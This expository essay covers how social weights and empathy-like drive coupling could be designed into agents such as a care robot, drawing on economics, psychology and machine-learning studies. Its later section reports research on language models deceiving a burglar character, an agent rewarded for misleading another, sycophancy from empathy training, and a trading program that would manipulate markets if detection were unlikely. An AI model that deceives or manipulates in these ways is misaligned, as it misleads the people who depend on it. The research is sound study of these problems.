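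The actual scales cover only part of the circle. Their angles run from −16.26° to 61.39°, according to *Alexithymic But Not Autistic Traits Impair Prosocial Behavior*, so someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39°. The tangent of that angle is 1.83, but the person may give their own payoff no weight at all, so a designer cannot take λ directly from a measured angle. Researchers usually sort the angles into bands instead. *Slow touch targeting CT-fibres does not increase prosocial behaviour* classifies people as altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°.

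Very few people are altruists by this standard. *Future of nature, our future* reports that 77.3% of a Polish sample and 83.4% of a Swedish one were prosocial, while only one Pole and two Swedes were altruistic. Participants divided imaginary money with a stranger, so they may have been more generous than they would be with their own. Even so, a designer who copied the typical person's weight into a machine would not make the machine an altruist.

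Cooperation is not always evidence of a positive λ either. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) models players who weigh their own payoff against how well their action complies with a social norm. The model has no term for other players' payoffs, in line with experiments in which people ignored their neighbours' earnings. It still reproduced the fall in cooperation among 625 people in a repeated game, from 60% to about 35%. The model's parameters came from the same experiments, so the fit is only moderate evidence for the paper's explanation. But the model does show that a machine could cooperate as people do without giving any weight to anyone else's welfare.

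### Inequity aversion

Two people with the same angle can have different aims. As *Heart rate variability is associated with social value orientation in males* explains, nine further items in the slider test separate people who want the largest joint total from people who want the smallest difference between the payoffs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for the second aim in 1999. For two people, it is

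utility = own payoff − α × (other's lead) − β × (own lead)

A person's lead is the amount by which their payoff exceeds the other person's, or zero if it does not. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and α ≥ β, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

This is equivalent to a social weight λ that depends on who is ahead. When the agent is ahead, the formula rearranges to (1 − β) × own + β × other, so λ is β/(1 − β). When the agent is behind, it becomes (1 + α) × own − α × other, so λ is −α/(1 + α). With β = 0.5 and α = 1, the agent acts as a utilitarian while it is ahead. Once it falls behind, its λ is −0.5, and it will give up 1 unit of its own payoff to reduce the other person's by more than 2.

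The formula works badly for the care robot. With more than two people, Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps over everyone else. If the robot and the residents all start level, recharging scores 4 − 4β, helping Ann scores −1 − 4.5α, and helping both scores −6 − 11α. Since β is less than 1, recharging always scores highest. Helping people leaves the robot worse off than they are, and the formula penalizes that. A designer who cares about equality between Ann and Ben should leave the robot out of the comparison.

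### Weights that fall with distance

Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022), in *Computational Transcendence*, describe an agent by what it identifies with. It has a set of individuals or groups whose interests it shares, a distance d to each of them, and an elasticity γ between 0 and 1. Its utility is

utility = (sum of γ^d × payoff over everyone in the set) / (sum of γ^d)

The agent is in its own set at distance 0, so its own payoff has a weight of 1 before the division. If γ is 0.5, someone at distance 1 has a weight of 0.5 and someone at distance 2 has 0.25. The division makes the weights add up to 1 and does not change which option scores highest.

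Suppose the care robot has γ = 0.8, with Ann at distance 1 and Ben at distance 2, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.64. Before the division, recharging scores 4, helping Ann 4.6, and helping both 1.2, so the robot helps Ann. If Ann were at distance 2 instead, helping her would score only 3.48 and the robot would recharge, although her need would be just as great. This is close to the common-sense view that people owe more to those near them. Utilitarianism instead requires γ = 1, which gives everyone in the set a weight of 1 at any distance. In this model, a weight above 1 is possible only if the agent is further from itself than from others. Deshmukh and Srinivasa mention such "selfless" agents but do not study them.

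They illustrate the model with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, two cooperators get 6 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players are at distance 1, so that λ equals γ, and each thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Leaving out the common factors, cooperating is worth (6 + 6λ) + 10λ and defecting is worth 10 + (1 + λ), so cooperating is better when λ is greater than 1/3.

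That threshold depends on what the player expects. A player who is sure the other will cooperate values cooperating at 6 + 6λ and defecting at 10, so it cooperates only if λ is above 2/3. If it is sure the other will defect, the values are 10λ and 1 + λ, and it cooperates if λ is above 1/9. An agent with a weight between 1/9 and 2/3 will therefore cooperate with a player it expects to defect, but exploit one it expects to cooperate.

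Deshmukh and Srinivasa also simulated a network of 100 agents that chose whether to forward one another's messages. Delivery was worth 10 to the sender, and forwarding a message reduced the forwarding agent's payoff by a base amount of 1. At low γ, agents dropped more messages than they forwarded, and as γ rose they came to forward all of them. This is not surprising, since γ adds the sender's benefit to the forwarding agent's score.

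The simulated agents also changed their distances from one another over time. If a neighbour accounted for a larger share of an agent's costs than of its benefits, the agent moved further from that neighbour, and the neighbour's weight fell. This protects a network against freeloaders, but in a care home it could gradually reduce the weight given to the residents who need the most work.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

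The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed an agent that does not weigh other people's welfare at all. *Homo moralis*, as they called it in 2013, considers what would happen to itself if others acted as it does:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff given what others do + κ × own payoff if everyone acted likewise

The number κ runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1. Against a player who cooperates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 10(1 − κ) + κ, or 10 − 9κ, so *Homo moralis* cooperates when κ is above 4/9.

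κ differs most clearly from λ when a single act does no harm. Suppose a thousand delivery robots can each save 1 unit of energy by crossing a lawn. The lawn survives a few crossings, but if all the robots cross, it dies and each robot loses 5 units. When no other robot is crossing, one robot's crossing doesn't affect the others, so a robot with any λ will cross. For *Homo moralis*, crossing is worth (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × (1 − 5), or 1 − 5κ, and staying on the path is worth 0, so it stays on the path if κ is above 0.2.

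Alger and Weibull argued that evolution can favour such preferences when individuals tend to meet others like themselves. This may help explain why people have these preferences, but it does not justify them. The formula is also hard to apply to the care robot, though it suits fleets of similar machines better. Ann is not choosing between recharging and helping, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to act as the robot does.

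### What the numbers leave out

An egoist's formula needs an account of what is good for the agent. For a machine, many designers would take this to mean the interests of its user. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, define their purely self-interested machine as one whose utility function counts only its user's interests. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, likewise have the machine reason on behalf of a person, family or business, and do not allow it to reason on its own behalf. The choice of beneficiary can change what the machine does. A smart home acting for a family may call the police when it detects domestic abuse, while one acting for the abusive husband may not.

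Even with a single beneficiary, it can be unclear which of that person's interests should count. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of muffins. They expect an egoist robot to bake them, because that would satisfy the owner in the short term. But if the owner's interests include being healthy in ten years, an egoist robot should perhaps refuse, even though λ is 0 in both cases.

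An egoist machine's good behaviour also depends on the penalties it expects. Nerantzi and Sartor consider a trading program that can manipulate a market or trade honestly. Honest trading is worth 2. Manipulation is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, and the chance of detection is 20%, so its expected value is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6. A penalty of 100 on detection reduces this to −10.4, and the program trades honestly. But if the chance of detection fell to 5%, manipulation would be worth 4.9 and the program would choose it again. A positive social weight, λ, can prevent manipulation even without detection. If manipulation cost other traders 20, a program with λ above 0.4 would trade honestly even if it were certain to escape detection.

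A utilitarian needs an account of welfare and a way to put different people's welfare on one scale. Edgeworth took it as an axiom that all pleasures can be measured on one scale. Rautenbach and Keet represent welfare by the five needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, and let users remove a need they do not value, such as love. If a user removed love, the robot could have λ = 1 and still give no weight to Ann's loneliness.

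The robot's choice also depends on the formula adding up the changes in others' welfare. If it averaged them, helping Ann would score −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 at λ = 1, and the robot would recharge. But adding them gives even a small λ a large effect in a large group. In a home with fifty residents, a robot with λ = 0.1 would give up 4 units of its own welfare to bring each resident 1, since 0.1 × 50 = 5.

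Nerantzi and Sartor doubt that an impartially benevolent machine would be practical, because it would have to work out the effects of each act on everyone. They think it could work where the effects are well specified, as when a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident tries to minimise the total harm to passengers and pedestrians. A care home is probably somewhere in between, because the robot can list the residents but may not know that Ann's daughter will worry if Ann misses a call.

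An altruistic agent gives its own welfare no weight, so it is indifferent between two ways of helping Ann and Ben that do them equal good, even if one drains its battery and the other wrecks its motor. Since the agent has to keep working long enough to help, a designer could at least add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the option that harms the agent less.

An altruist robot that looks further ahead may conserve its battery even though it doesn't value the battery for its own sake. Suppose that helping both residents today leaves the robot out of action tomorrow, while helping only Ann today leaves it able to help her again tomorrow. Over two days, helping both today brings the residents 10 and helping only Ann brings 14, so the robot helps only Ann. But its weights don't specify how far ahead it should look.

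An agent with a high social weight may also fail to notice that others are exploiting it. In Deshmukh and Srinivasa's game, an agent with γ = 1 that cooperates with a defector gets a payoff of 0, but its utility is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 because it counts half of the defector's gain as its own. Mutual defection would give it a utility of only 1. If it chooses actions by utility alone, it will keep cooperating until it runs out of resources.

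### Who gets a weight

The sum in the formula runs over "others", and the designer has to decide who they are. If the designer leaves Ben out, helping both Ann and Ben scores −6 + 5λ, which is lower than the −1 + 7λ for helping only Ann at any positive λ. No social weight would then make the robot help both, and even an altruist robot would help only Ann. At λ = 1, the robot helps only Ann whether or not Ben is included, so its behaviour in this case would not reveal the omission.

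Some designers specify a group whose members count. In *From computational ethics to morality*, Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) point out that a reward defined over all of humanity gives utilitarianism and one defined over a single individual gives ethical egoism, with families and larger groups in between. Rautenbach and Keet's models contain a list of the kinds of being that matter, which can include humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings. Their standard utilitarian model includes only humans.

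Edgeworth preferred a graded scale, and his version of it is a warning. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the scheme from a book that Edgeworth published in 1877. A being's pleasure is

pleasure = k × (f(y) − f(b))

where y is the amount of stimulus it receives, b is the lowest amount that gives it any pleasure, and f is a curve that flattens out as y increases. The number k is the being's capacity for pleasure, which Edgeworth thought depended on its place in the order of evolution. He remarked that sound utilitarianism had never meant a gorilla like Mr Pongo, then a celebrity, to count for one.

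Maximising total pleasure means giving more to those with a greater capacity for it. If f is a logarithm and k is 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, the robot should divide an hour of its attention into 40 minutes for Ann and 20 for Ben. Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes, and claimed that an educated man had a greater capacity for pleasure than a pauper. He admitted that nobody could measure these differences precisely, but thought they could be judged roughly by who was most apt to enjoy the "higher" pleasures, a test likely to favour people like himself.

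Historians disagree about where Edgeworth's scheme went wrong. Peter Newman held that Edgeworth turned a harmless utilitarianism, in which capacity differed only between individuals, into something closer to eugenics. Baccini argues that inequality was built into the scheme from the start, and that the comparison with animals made unequal weights for people look scientific.

Either way, the inequality comes from k, which looks like a fact about how much pleasure people get from a given benefit. It does not come from λ, because Edgeworth counted a unit of pleasure equally, whoever felt it. A designer could therefore set λ = 1 for every resident and still favour some of them through the robot's estimates of how much its help is worth to each. Anyone checking such a robot for impartiality would have to inspect those estimates as well as the weights.

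### Modelling whole theories

Rautenbach and Keet instead write out an entire ethical theory in a form that a computer can read. For each theory, they specify on whose behalf the machine acts, which kinds of being matter, whether acts are judged by their consequences, and what the theory's principles are. Each principle classifies something, such as lying or satisfying a need, as good or bad, and applies to the agent, to others or to both. They turn the utilitarian model into the egoist one by keeping the same principles but applying them only to the agent, which corresponds to changing λ from 1 to 0.

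The models can also represent considerations that the formula leaves out. One setting determines how far the machine should discount a request from someone who is drunk or grieving, which matters if a resident with an alcohol problem asks the care robot for another drink. Rautenbach and Keet also model Kantianism and a Christian divine command theory based on the Ten Commandments. In one of their cases, a runaway train will kill five people unless the machine diverts it towards one worker. Under the utilitarian model, the machine diverts the train to save more lives, and under the egoist model it does so because five deaths would be worse for the railway company's business. Under the Kantian and divine command models, it leaves the train alone because killing the worker is wrong in itself, which no value of λ can express.

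However, the principles contain no amounts. The utilitarian model counts satisfying Ann's needs and satisfying Ben's needs as each good, but it has no figures like the 7 for satisfying Ann alone or the 5 each for satisfying both. A machine using the model would still need such numbers to decide whether to keep Ben waiting.

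## Connecting the agent's drives to other people's needs

A social weight has no effect unless the agent can estimate how its actions change other people's welfare. The care robot already had the figures for Ann and Ben, but a real robot would have to work them out from what it can see and hear.

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone else thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. In a drive-based agent, the counterpart of affective empathy is affective coupling. The designer adds another individual's deficit to the agent's own drive, so that the other's need motivates the agent.

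### Seeing a need and acting on it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested whether seeing another's need is enough to make an agent help. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it through a mesh with a monkey that had none. One agent, the Possessor, has the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. A run lasts at most 2,000 steps and ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, so a long run means both survived.

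The Possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the fall in its drive. In two of the four conditions, that drive includes the Partner's:

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner

with w = 0.5. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times.

| Condition | Possessor sees Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
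| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the Partner is Low |

In the affective condition, the Partner's energy affects the reward, but the Possessor cannot see that energy when choosing an action. The Possessor therefore learns a habit of giving. A care robot built like this might bring Ann a glass of water every hour without checking whether she was thirsty.

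The cognitive condition fails because of how the simulation is set up. Passing food always carries some risk that the Possessor's own energy will drop, and eating carries none, so a Possessor that considers only its own energy always does better by eating. It can see that the Partner is Low, but it has no reason to use that information. The simulation illustrates the difference between knowledge and motive, but it does not show that cognitive empathy never leads to helping, because an egoist that could read others well would also help when helping benefits the helper.

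The weight w plays the same role as λ. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for High energy and 3.00 for Low, a difference of roughly 2.94. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Over one step, passing the food reduces the combined drive by w × 2.94 but adds an expected 0.1 × 2.94, because the Possessor may become Low itself. Passing is therefore better if w is above 0.1, which is again the helper's loss divided by the other's gain. Yoshida and Man used only w = 0.5, so their experiments do not show how little coupling would be enough. If both agents are Low, a Possessor with w = 0.5 does better by eating first.

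The same pattern appeared in two environments where helping takes more work. In the first, a row of five positions, the Partner is stuck at the left end and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to fetch the food and carry it across. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each portion of food, and the drive is the square of the energy level. The run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1, so overfeeding can also end it.

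In the second environment, a two-dimensional field, both agents can move, collect food and pass it to each other. An agent cannot move if its energy is below −0.7, and at each step an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it immobile in this way. Energy falls by 0.001 per step and the run ends at −1, so an injured agent has about 300 steps to live unless its partner feeds it. In one run with coupling, an agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then move again. Agents without coupling did not learn to help, even though each might later need rescuing. Accidents may have been too rare for them to learn the value of a living partner.

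Language models seem to do better at understanding feelings than at sharing them. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave small and large models standardised psychological tests. The models did well on cognitive empathy but scored significantly lower than human participants on affective empathy. The affective scores are hard to interpret, because we cannot tell from a model's test answers whether anyone's distress changes what it pursues.

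### Reading someone else's state

In these experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy. In further experiments on food sharing and the grid, the Possessor had to infer it from an outward expression, much as a person might from a face. Each agent has an encoder, a fixed network with random settings that turns its energy level into an expression made of five numbers, which the other agent can see. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression, squares the result to estimate the Partner's drive, and adds half of that to its own drive.

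The table shows the average length of the grid runs in steps, with 95% confidence intervals. "Raw" means that the Possessor also observes the Partner's expression when choosing an action, and "decoded" means that it observes the energy level it has inferred.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
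| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the Possessors in the cognitive condition probably gave their Partners almost no food. With coupling and a trained decoder, runs lasted six to eight times as long. The full condition did best, but its interval overlaps the affective condition's, so these figures are weak evidence that observing the Partner helps once the drives are coupled.

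Runs with coupling were also fairly long when the decoder was untrained, which surprised Yoshida and Man. An untrained decoder has random settings, so the energy level it infers may not resemble the real one. The effect did not appear in the food-sharing environment, and Yoshida and Man suspect it is related to energy being continuous on the grid. It may also occur because the drive is a square. A decoder that reads an energy of −0.4 as 0.4, or as −0.2, still produces a drive that falls as the Partner approaches its set point, so the Possessor can still learn to feed it. This would explain the wide intervals if some random decoders worked this way and others did not. The Partner's survival therefore does not prove that the Possessor reads the Partner's energy correctly.

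The method relies on the two agents being alike. Yoshida and Man give both agents the same encoder because they assume that animals of one species express their states in similar ways. A robot and a person do not share such a mechanism, and people also differ from one another.

Suppose an expression is a single number and the robot's own expression is twice its deficit, so its decoder halves any expression it receives. Ann is less expressive than the robot, and her expression only equals her deficit. If her deficit is 0.8, the robot infers 0.4 and estimates her drive at 0.16 instead of 0.64. Her need then counts a quarter as much as it should, as if the designer had cut w from 0.5 to 0.125. Parkinson's disease often makes people's faces less expressive, so a care home could easily have residents like Ann.

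Other mistakes can make the robot do harm. For example, a resident with dementia might go quiet when she is in pain and chatter when she feels well. A robot that interprets noise as distress would try to keep her quiet, and its drive would fall as her pain got worse.

A person can exploit the coupling by faking distress. If Ben is at his set point but expresses a deficit of 0.8, he adds 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 to the robot's drive. If his expression doesn't change after the robot helps, the drive stays the same and the robot keeps helping. On the grid, ten unneeded portions in quick succession would take a Partner from its set point to the upper limit. The robot could check the expression against other evidence, such as when Ben last ate, but the more evidence it requires, the more often it will ignore people who are suffering and can't prove it.

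The robot may also be able to reduce its drive without helping anyone. If Ann's distress affects the robot only while it can perceive her, leaving the room reduces the drive as effectively as comforting her. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Against empathy-by-default*, a reader says that people sometimes avoid thinking about what someone else feels, which has few consequences for them if the other person has no power. The Possessor on the grid cannot avoid the Partner's distress in this way, because it cannot shut out the Partner's expression. A designer could remove the robot's incentive to leave by having it remember its last estimate of Ann's deficit and gradually raise that estimate until it checks on her again.

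### Putting welfare on one scale

Even a robot that judges everyone's needs correctly must have a common scale for comparing them. At λ = 0.5, recharging scores 4 and helping Ann scores −1 + 0.5 × 7 = 2.5, so the care robot recharges. If the designer measures Ann's welfare in units half as large, all her figures double. Helping her then scores −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6, so the robot helps. Doubling λ to 1 would have the same effect. The designer therefore has to fix the scale before a value of λ can determine how much Ann's welfare counts.

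Yoshida and Man avoid the problem because both of their agents have the same kind of energy and the same drive function. A robot and Ann have no such common measure, so nothing determines how many units of the robot's battery charge equal one unit of Ann's comfort.

How much a robot needs to compare welfare depends on the norm it follows. An egoist robot does not need to compare its welfare with anyone else's. An altruist robot has to compare Ann's welfare with Ben's, but not with its own. A utilitarian robot has to compare all three.

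The economist John Harsanyi defended such comparisons in the 1950s. He thought people make them by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes and circumstances. In his view, the same basic psychological laws govern everyone, and tastes differ because biology and experience differ. Someone who knew enough about these causes could allow for them. Yoshida and Man's decoder relies on a similar idea, since it extrapolates from the agent's own case to the other agent, assuming that both work the same way. But this idea is little help to a robot comparing itself with Ann, because the robot does not share her psychology.

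Harsanyi also proved a theorem that seems to support weighted sums. If individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. However, the theorem does not determine the weights, which depend on the units for each person's utility, so comparing utilities between people requires some other basis.

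The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. According to Adler's *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, the dominant view around the mid-twentieth century was that economists should avoid such comparisons, but many subfields now accept them, including those that evaluate policies by combining everyone's utilities in one function.

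*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) relies only on comparisons within one individual's preferences. A person can decide how much of her own welfare to give up for someone else without claiming that there is a correct rate of exchange. A designer could likewise treat λ as a record of the trade-offs the robot should make. This is workable, but the utilitarian claim that the robot counts everyone equally becomes much harder to check, because whether λ = 1 is impartial would depend on the scale the designer chose.

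One simple rule gives each person's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. This treats people equally in one sense, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. If Ann's outcomes range from severe pain to comfort, and Ben's from a dull television programme to a good one, then ending Ann's pain counts no more than giving Ben the better programme. A designer could instead measure something observable, such as hours of pain, but would then have to decide how pain compares with loneliness or boredom.

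### When each cares about the other

The calculation gets more complicated when the other party also cares about the agent. Let v₁ and v₂ be the welfare of two agents apart from their concern for each other, and suppose that each gives the other's total welfare, U, a weight of a:

U₁ = v₁ + a·U₂
U₂ = v₂ + a·U₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U₁ = (v₁ + a·v₂) / (1 − a²)

If v₁ and v₂ are both 1, U₁ is 2 when a is 0.5 and 10 when a is 0.9, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. Each agent's happiness makes the other happier, which makes the first happier again. At a = 0.5, successive rounds raise U₁ from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, approaching 2.

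Simon and colleagues give the example of a = 2, where the rounds produce 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing. The equations still have a solution, U₁ = −1, but it falls as v₁ or v₂ rises, so a better meal would make both agents worse off. For two agents with different weights, the total settles only if the product of the weights is less than 1. The economist Ted Bergstrom posed a puzzle about mutual love in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, where Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other.

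In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studied when a larger set of interdependent utilities gives each person a definite ranking of outcomes. He showed that well-behaved systems correspond to dominant-diagonal matrices, in which, roughly, each individual's own entry is larger than the sum of the entries for everyone else. If n agents all give one another the same weight a, then (n − 1) × a must be less than 1, so with eleven agents a must be below 0.1.

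With only two agents, the feedback does not change what either agent prefers. The factor 1/(1 − a²) multiplies the value of every option equally, so the first agent ranks options as if it were using v₁ + a·v₂. But the larger values can still change behavior if other parts of the design depend on their size. In Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture, for example, two robots that amplified each other's urges might deliberate less, because stronger urges raise arousal.

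With three or more agents, the feedback also changes their preferences, because each agent cares about another both directly and through third parties who care about it too. If three robots each give the others' total welfare a weight of 0.4, each one acts as if it gave the others' own welfare, v, a weight of 0.67. With eleven robots, a weight of 0.09 on total welfare is equivalent to a weight of 0.47 on own welfare. Someone who saw 0.09 in the code might wrongly conclude that the robots were nearly egoists.

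Simon and colleagues prevent runaway totals by making each agent's weights add up to 1:

V₁ = α·v₁ + (1 − α)·V₂

and likewise for the second agent. If α is 0.5 for both, this works out as V₁ = ⅔v₁ + ⅓v₂. If it is 0.1, V₁ is about 0.53v₁ + 0.47v₂. The two agents can still disagree about which option is better, however strong their altruism, unless they put no weight at all on their own welfare. In that case the equations say only that V₁ equals V₂, and leave both values undetermined.

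A simpler solution is to couple each agent only to the other's own welfare, v. Yoshida and Man's formula does this, since the Partner's drive depends only on its energy. David Bell and Ralph Keeney recommended the same restriction for decision analysis because also including the other's concern would count some benefits twice. Simon and colleagues reply that respecting someone's preferences includes respecting their concern for others, and that solving the equations for all the values at once resolves the double counting.

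Whether the robot counts people's concern for one another affects who gets help. Suppose Ann cares about Ben with a weight of 0.5, and nobody cares about another resident, Clara. If the robot counts Ann's concern, a benefit of 1 to Ben is worth 1.5, while the same benefit to Clara is worth 1. A utilitarian might accept this because Ann's pleasure at Ben's recovery is real, but Clara would have to wait longer for help because nobody cares about her.

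The robot's expressions can also create feedback. If its face displays its whole drive, including the part that comes from Ann's distress, Ann may see the robot's concern and become more anxious. The robot would then read her anxiety as greater need. To avoid this, a designer could have the face display only the robot's own needs.

### Self-other overlap in language models

Yoshida and Man's coupling is an explicit term in a formula. Some researchers have looked for a similar coupling in how a brain or a neural network represents itself and others. In 2023, Beren Millidge argued that empathy arises by default in a brain that learns to predict reward. In his account, the brain represents its own eating and someone else's eating in similar ways, so it comes to associate the reward from the first with the second as well.

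Byrnes disagrees, and gives the example of tofu and feta, which look similar. People who have tasted both learn to tell them apart, so liking one does not make them keep liking the other. In the same way, an observer neither tastes someone else's meal nor gets full from it, so the observer's brain will soon stop associating that meal with reward. Byrnes accepts that the representations of one's own meal and someone else's continue to overlap, since both involve the idea of eating, but he denies that this overlap motivates anyone to help unless some specific mechanism keeps the spillover from being unlearned. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the coupling term prevents this unlearning because it is part of the reward and learning cannot change it.

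Self-other overlap training tries to make a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) give a language model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whom they are about. In one prompt, the model is told it wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself, while in the other it has to suggest a room to Bob, a burglar who wants to steal the item. Training reduces the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts at one layer.

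In the test, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is, and Carauleanu and colleagues count an answer as deceptive if it directs him to the room with a cheap object. Training reduced the rate of deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.3% in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.4% in a Gemma model with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in a CalmeRys model with 78 billion. Simply asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. Scores on a general test of ability hardly changed for Mistral and fell slightly for the other two.

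These are large reductions, but the test closely resembles the training prompts, so the models may have learned to name the room with the expensive object without becoming more honest in general. Results on less similar scenarios were mixed. In a treasure hunt, deception fell to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. The link between overlap and honesty is also unclear in Gemma, which became much less deceptive even though one of the two measures of overlap did not change.

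Too much overlap would be a problem, because a robot that could not distinguish Ann's beliefs from its own would not know what she needed to be told. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still identify where Bob thought an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Accuracy stayed at 100% for Mistral and Gemma and fell to 95.2% for CalmeRys.

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that knows which of two landmarks is the goal and earns reward for luring a second agent to the wrong one. Adding overlap training made it behave much more like an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for deception. Byrnes's argument suggests that deception would return if training continued on the same reward without the overlap term. Carauleanu and colleagues do not report testing this, and they leave to future work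 any tests on models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

Even if the honesty lasts, it is different from concern for others. In the main test, the honest answer helps a burglar. Affective coupling gives an agent a reason to improve someone's condition, whereas overlap training makes the model treat Bob's request more like its own. A care robot trained this way might answer Ann truthfully and still leave her waiting.

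More recent work suggests that ordinary language models distinguish harm to themselves from harm to others. *The Pain Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that responds more strongly to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering, with a gap of 1.03 on the paper's scale. Word similarity does not explain the gap, which was much smaller or reversed in four sets of word embeddings (simpler numerical representations of words). When users aimed the same insults at themselves instead of the model, the response was weaker in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. If this direction worked like a drive, most of the models would resemble an agent with a low social weight.

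Training a model to respond with more empathy can also have unwanted effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which empathy-centred reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model more empathetic, but also slightly more sycophantic, less honest about its beliefs and worse at recalling facts. A single training run on one model is weak evidence about empathy training in general. The paper suggests testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together, so that a model would earn less reward for comforting someone with a false answer.

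## How urgency and satisfaction change the moral weights

In a drive-based agent, the effective weight of a need is its base weight times its current urgency. The care robot therefore gives its own needs more weight when its battery is low and less when it is charged, and the norm it follows depends on its condition. So far λ has been a constant, so the robot's own welfare has counted the same at any battery level.

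### One set of weights, three kinds of conduct

Suppose the designer sets λ = 1 and multiplies the robot's own welfare changes by a number k that reflects how urgent its needs are. Recharging then scores 4k, helping only Ann scores −k + 7, and helping both residents scores −6k + 10. Helping both beats helping only Ann when k is below 0.6, and recharging beats helping only Ann when k is above 1.4.

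To connect k with the battery, let the set point be 80 and let k be the gap divided by 50.

| Battery level | k | Recharge | Help Ann | Help both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.6 | **7.6** |
| 30 | 1.0 | 4 | **6** | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | **6** | 5.5 | 1 |

The robot helps both residents when the battery is above 50, helps only Ann between 10 and 50, and recharges below 10. Over one shift, the same base weights make it act like an altruist, a utilitarian and an egoist. Anyone who tested the robot only when freshly charged would overestimate how much it will do for people later in the day.

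Multiplying the robot's own changes by k has the same effect on its choices as dividing λ by k. The effective social weight is thus 2.5 at a battery level of 60 and 0.67 at a level of 5. At the set point, k is 0 and the robot is a true altruist. It never becomes a true egoist, because k is only 1.6 even when the battery is empty. At that level, the robot would still give up 2 so that others gained 4.

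The residents' needs can also become more urgent. If their welfare changes are multiplied by m, the robot's choice depends on the ratio k/m. At a battery level of 5, the robot would help Ann again if m rose to 1.5, because k/m would return to 1.

Whether this departs from utilitarianism depends on what the figures measure. If the 4 for recharging is an amount of charge, k corrects for charge being worth more to a nearly empty robot, and a utilitarian should want that correction. If the 4 already measures welfare, k counts the urgency a second time and biases the robot towards itself or towards others.

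Animals shift their priorities in a similar way. Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, note that hunger makes searching for food more desirable and unrelated activities, such as play, less desirable. They also describe robots that work this way. One mobile robot explores until simulated hormones for fatigue or hunger rise, then looks for a light or for a black stripe on the floor. A humanoid robot has drives for sociality, exploration, survival, security and play, and prioritizes among them when they compete. If survival takes priority, such a robot attends to people only while it is in good condition.

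### Reward as a fall in drive

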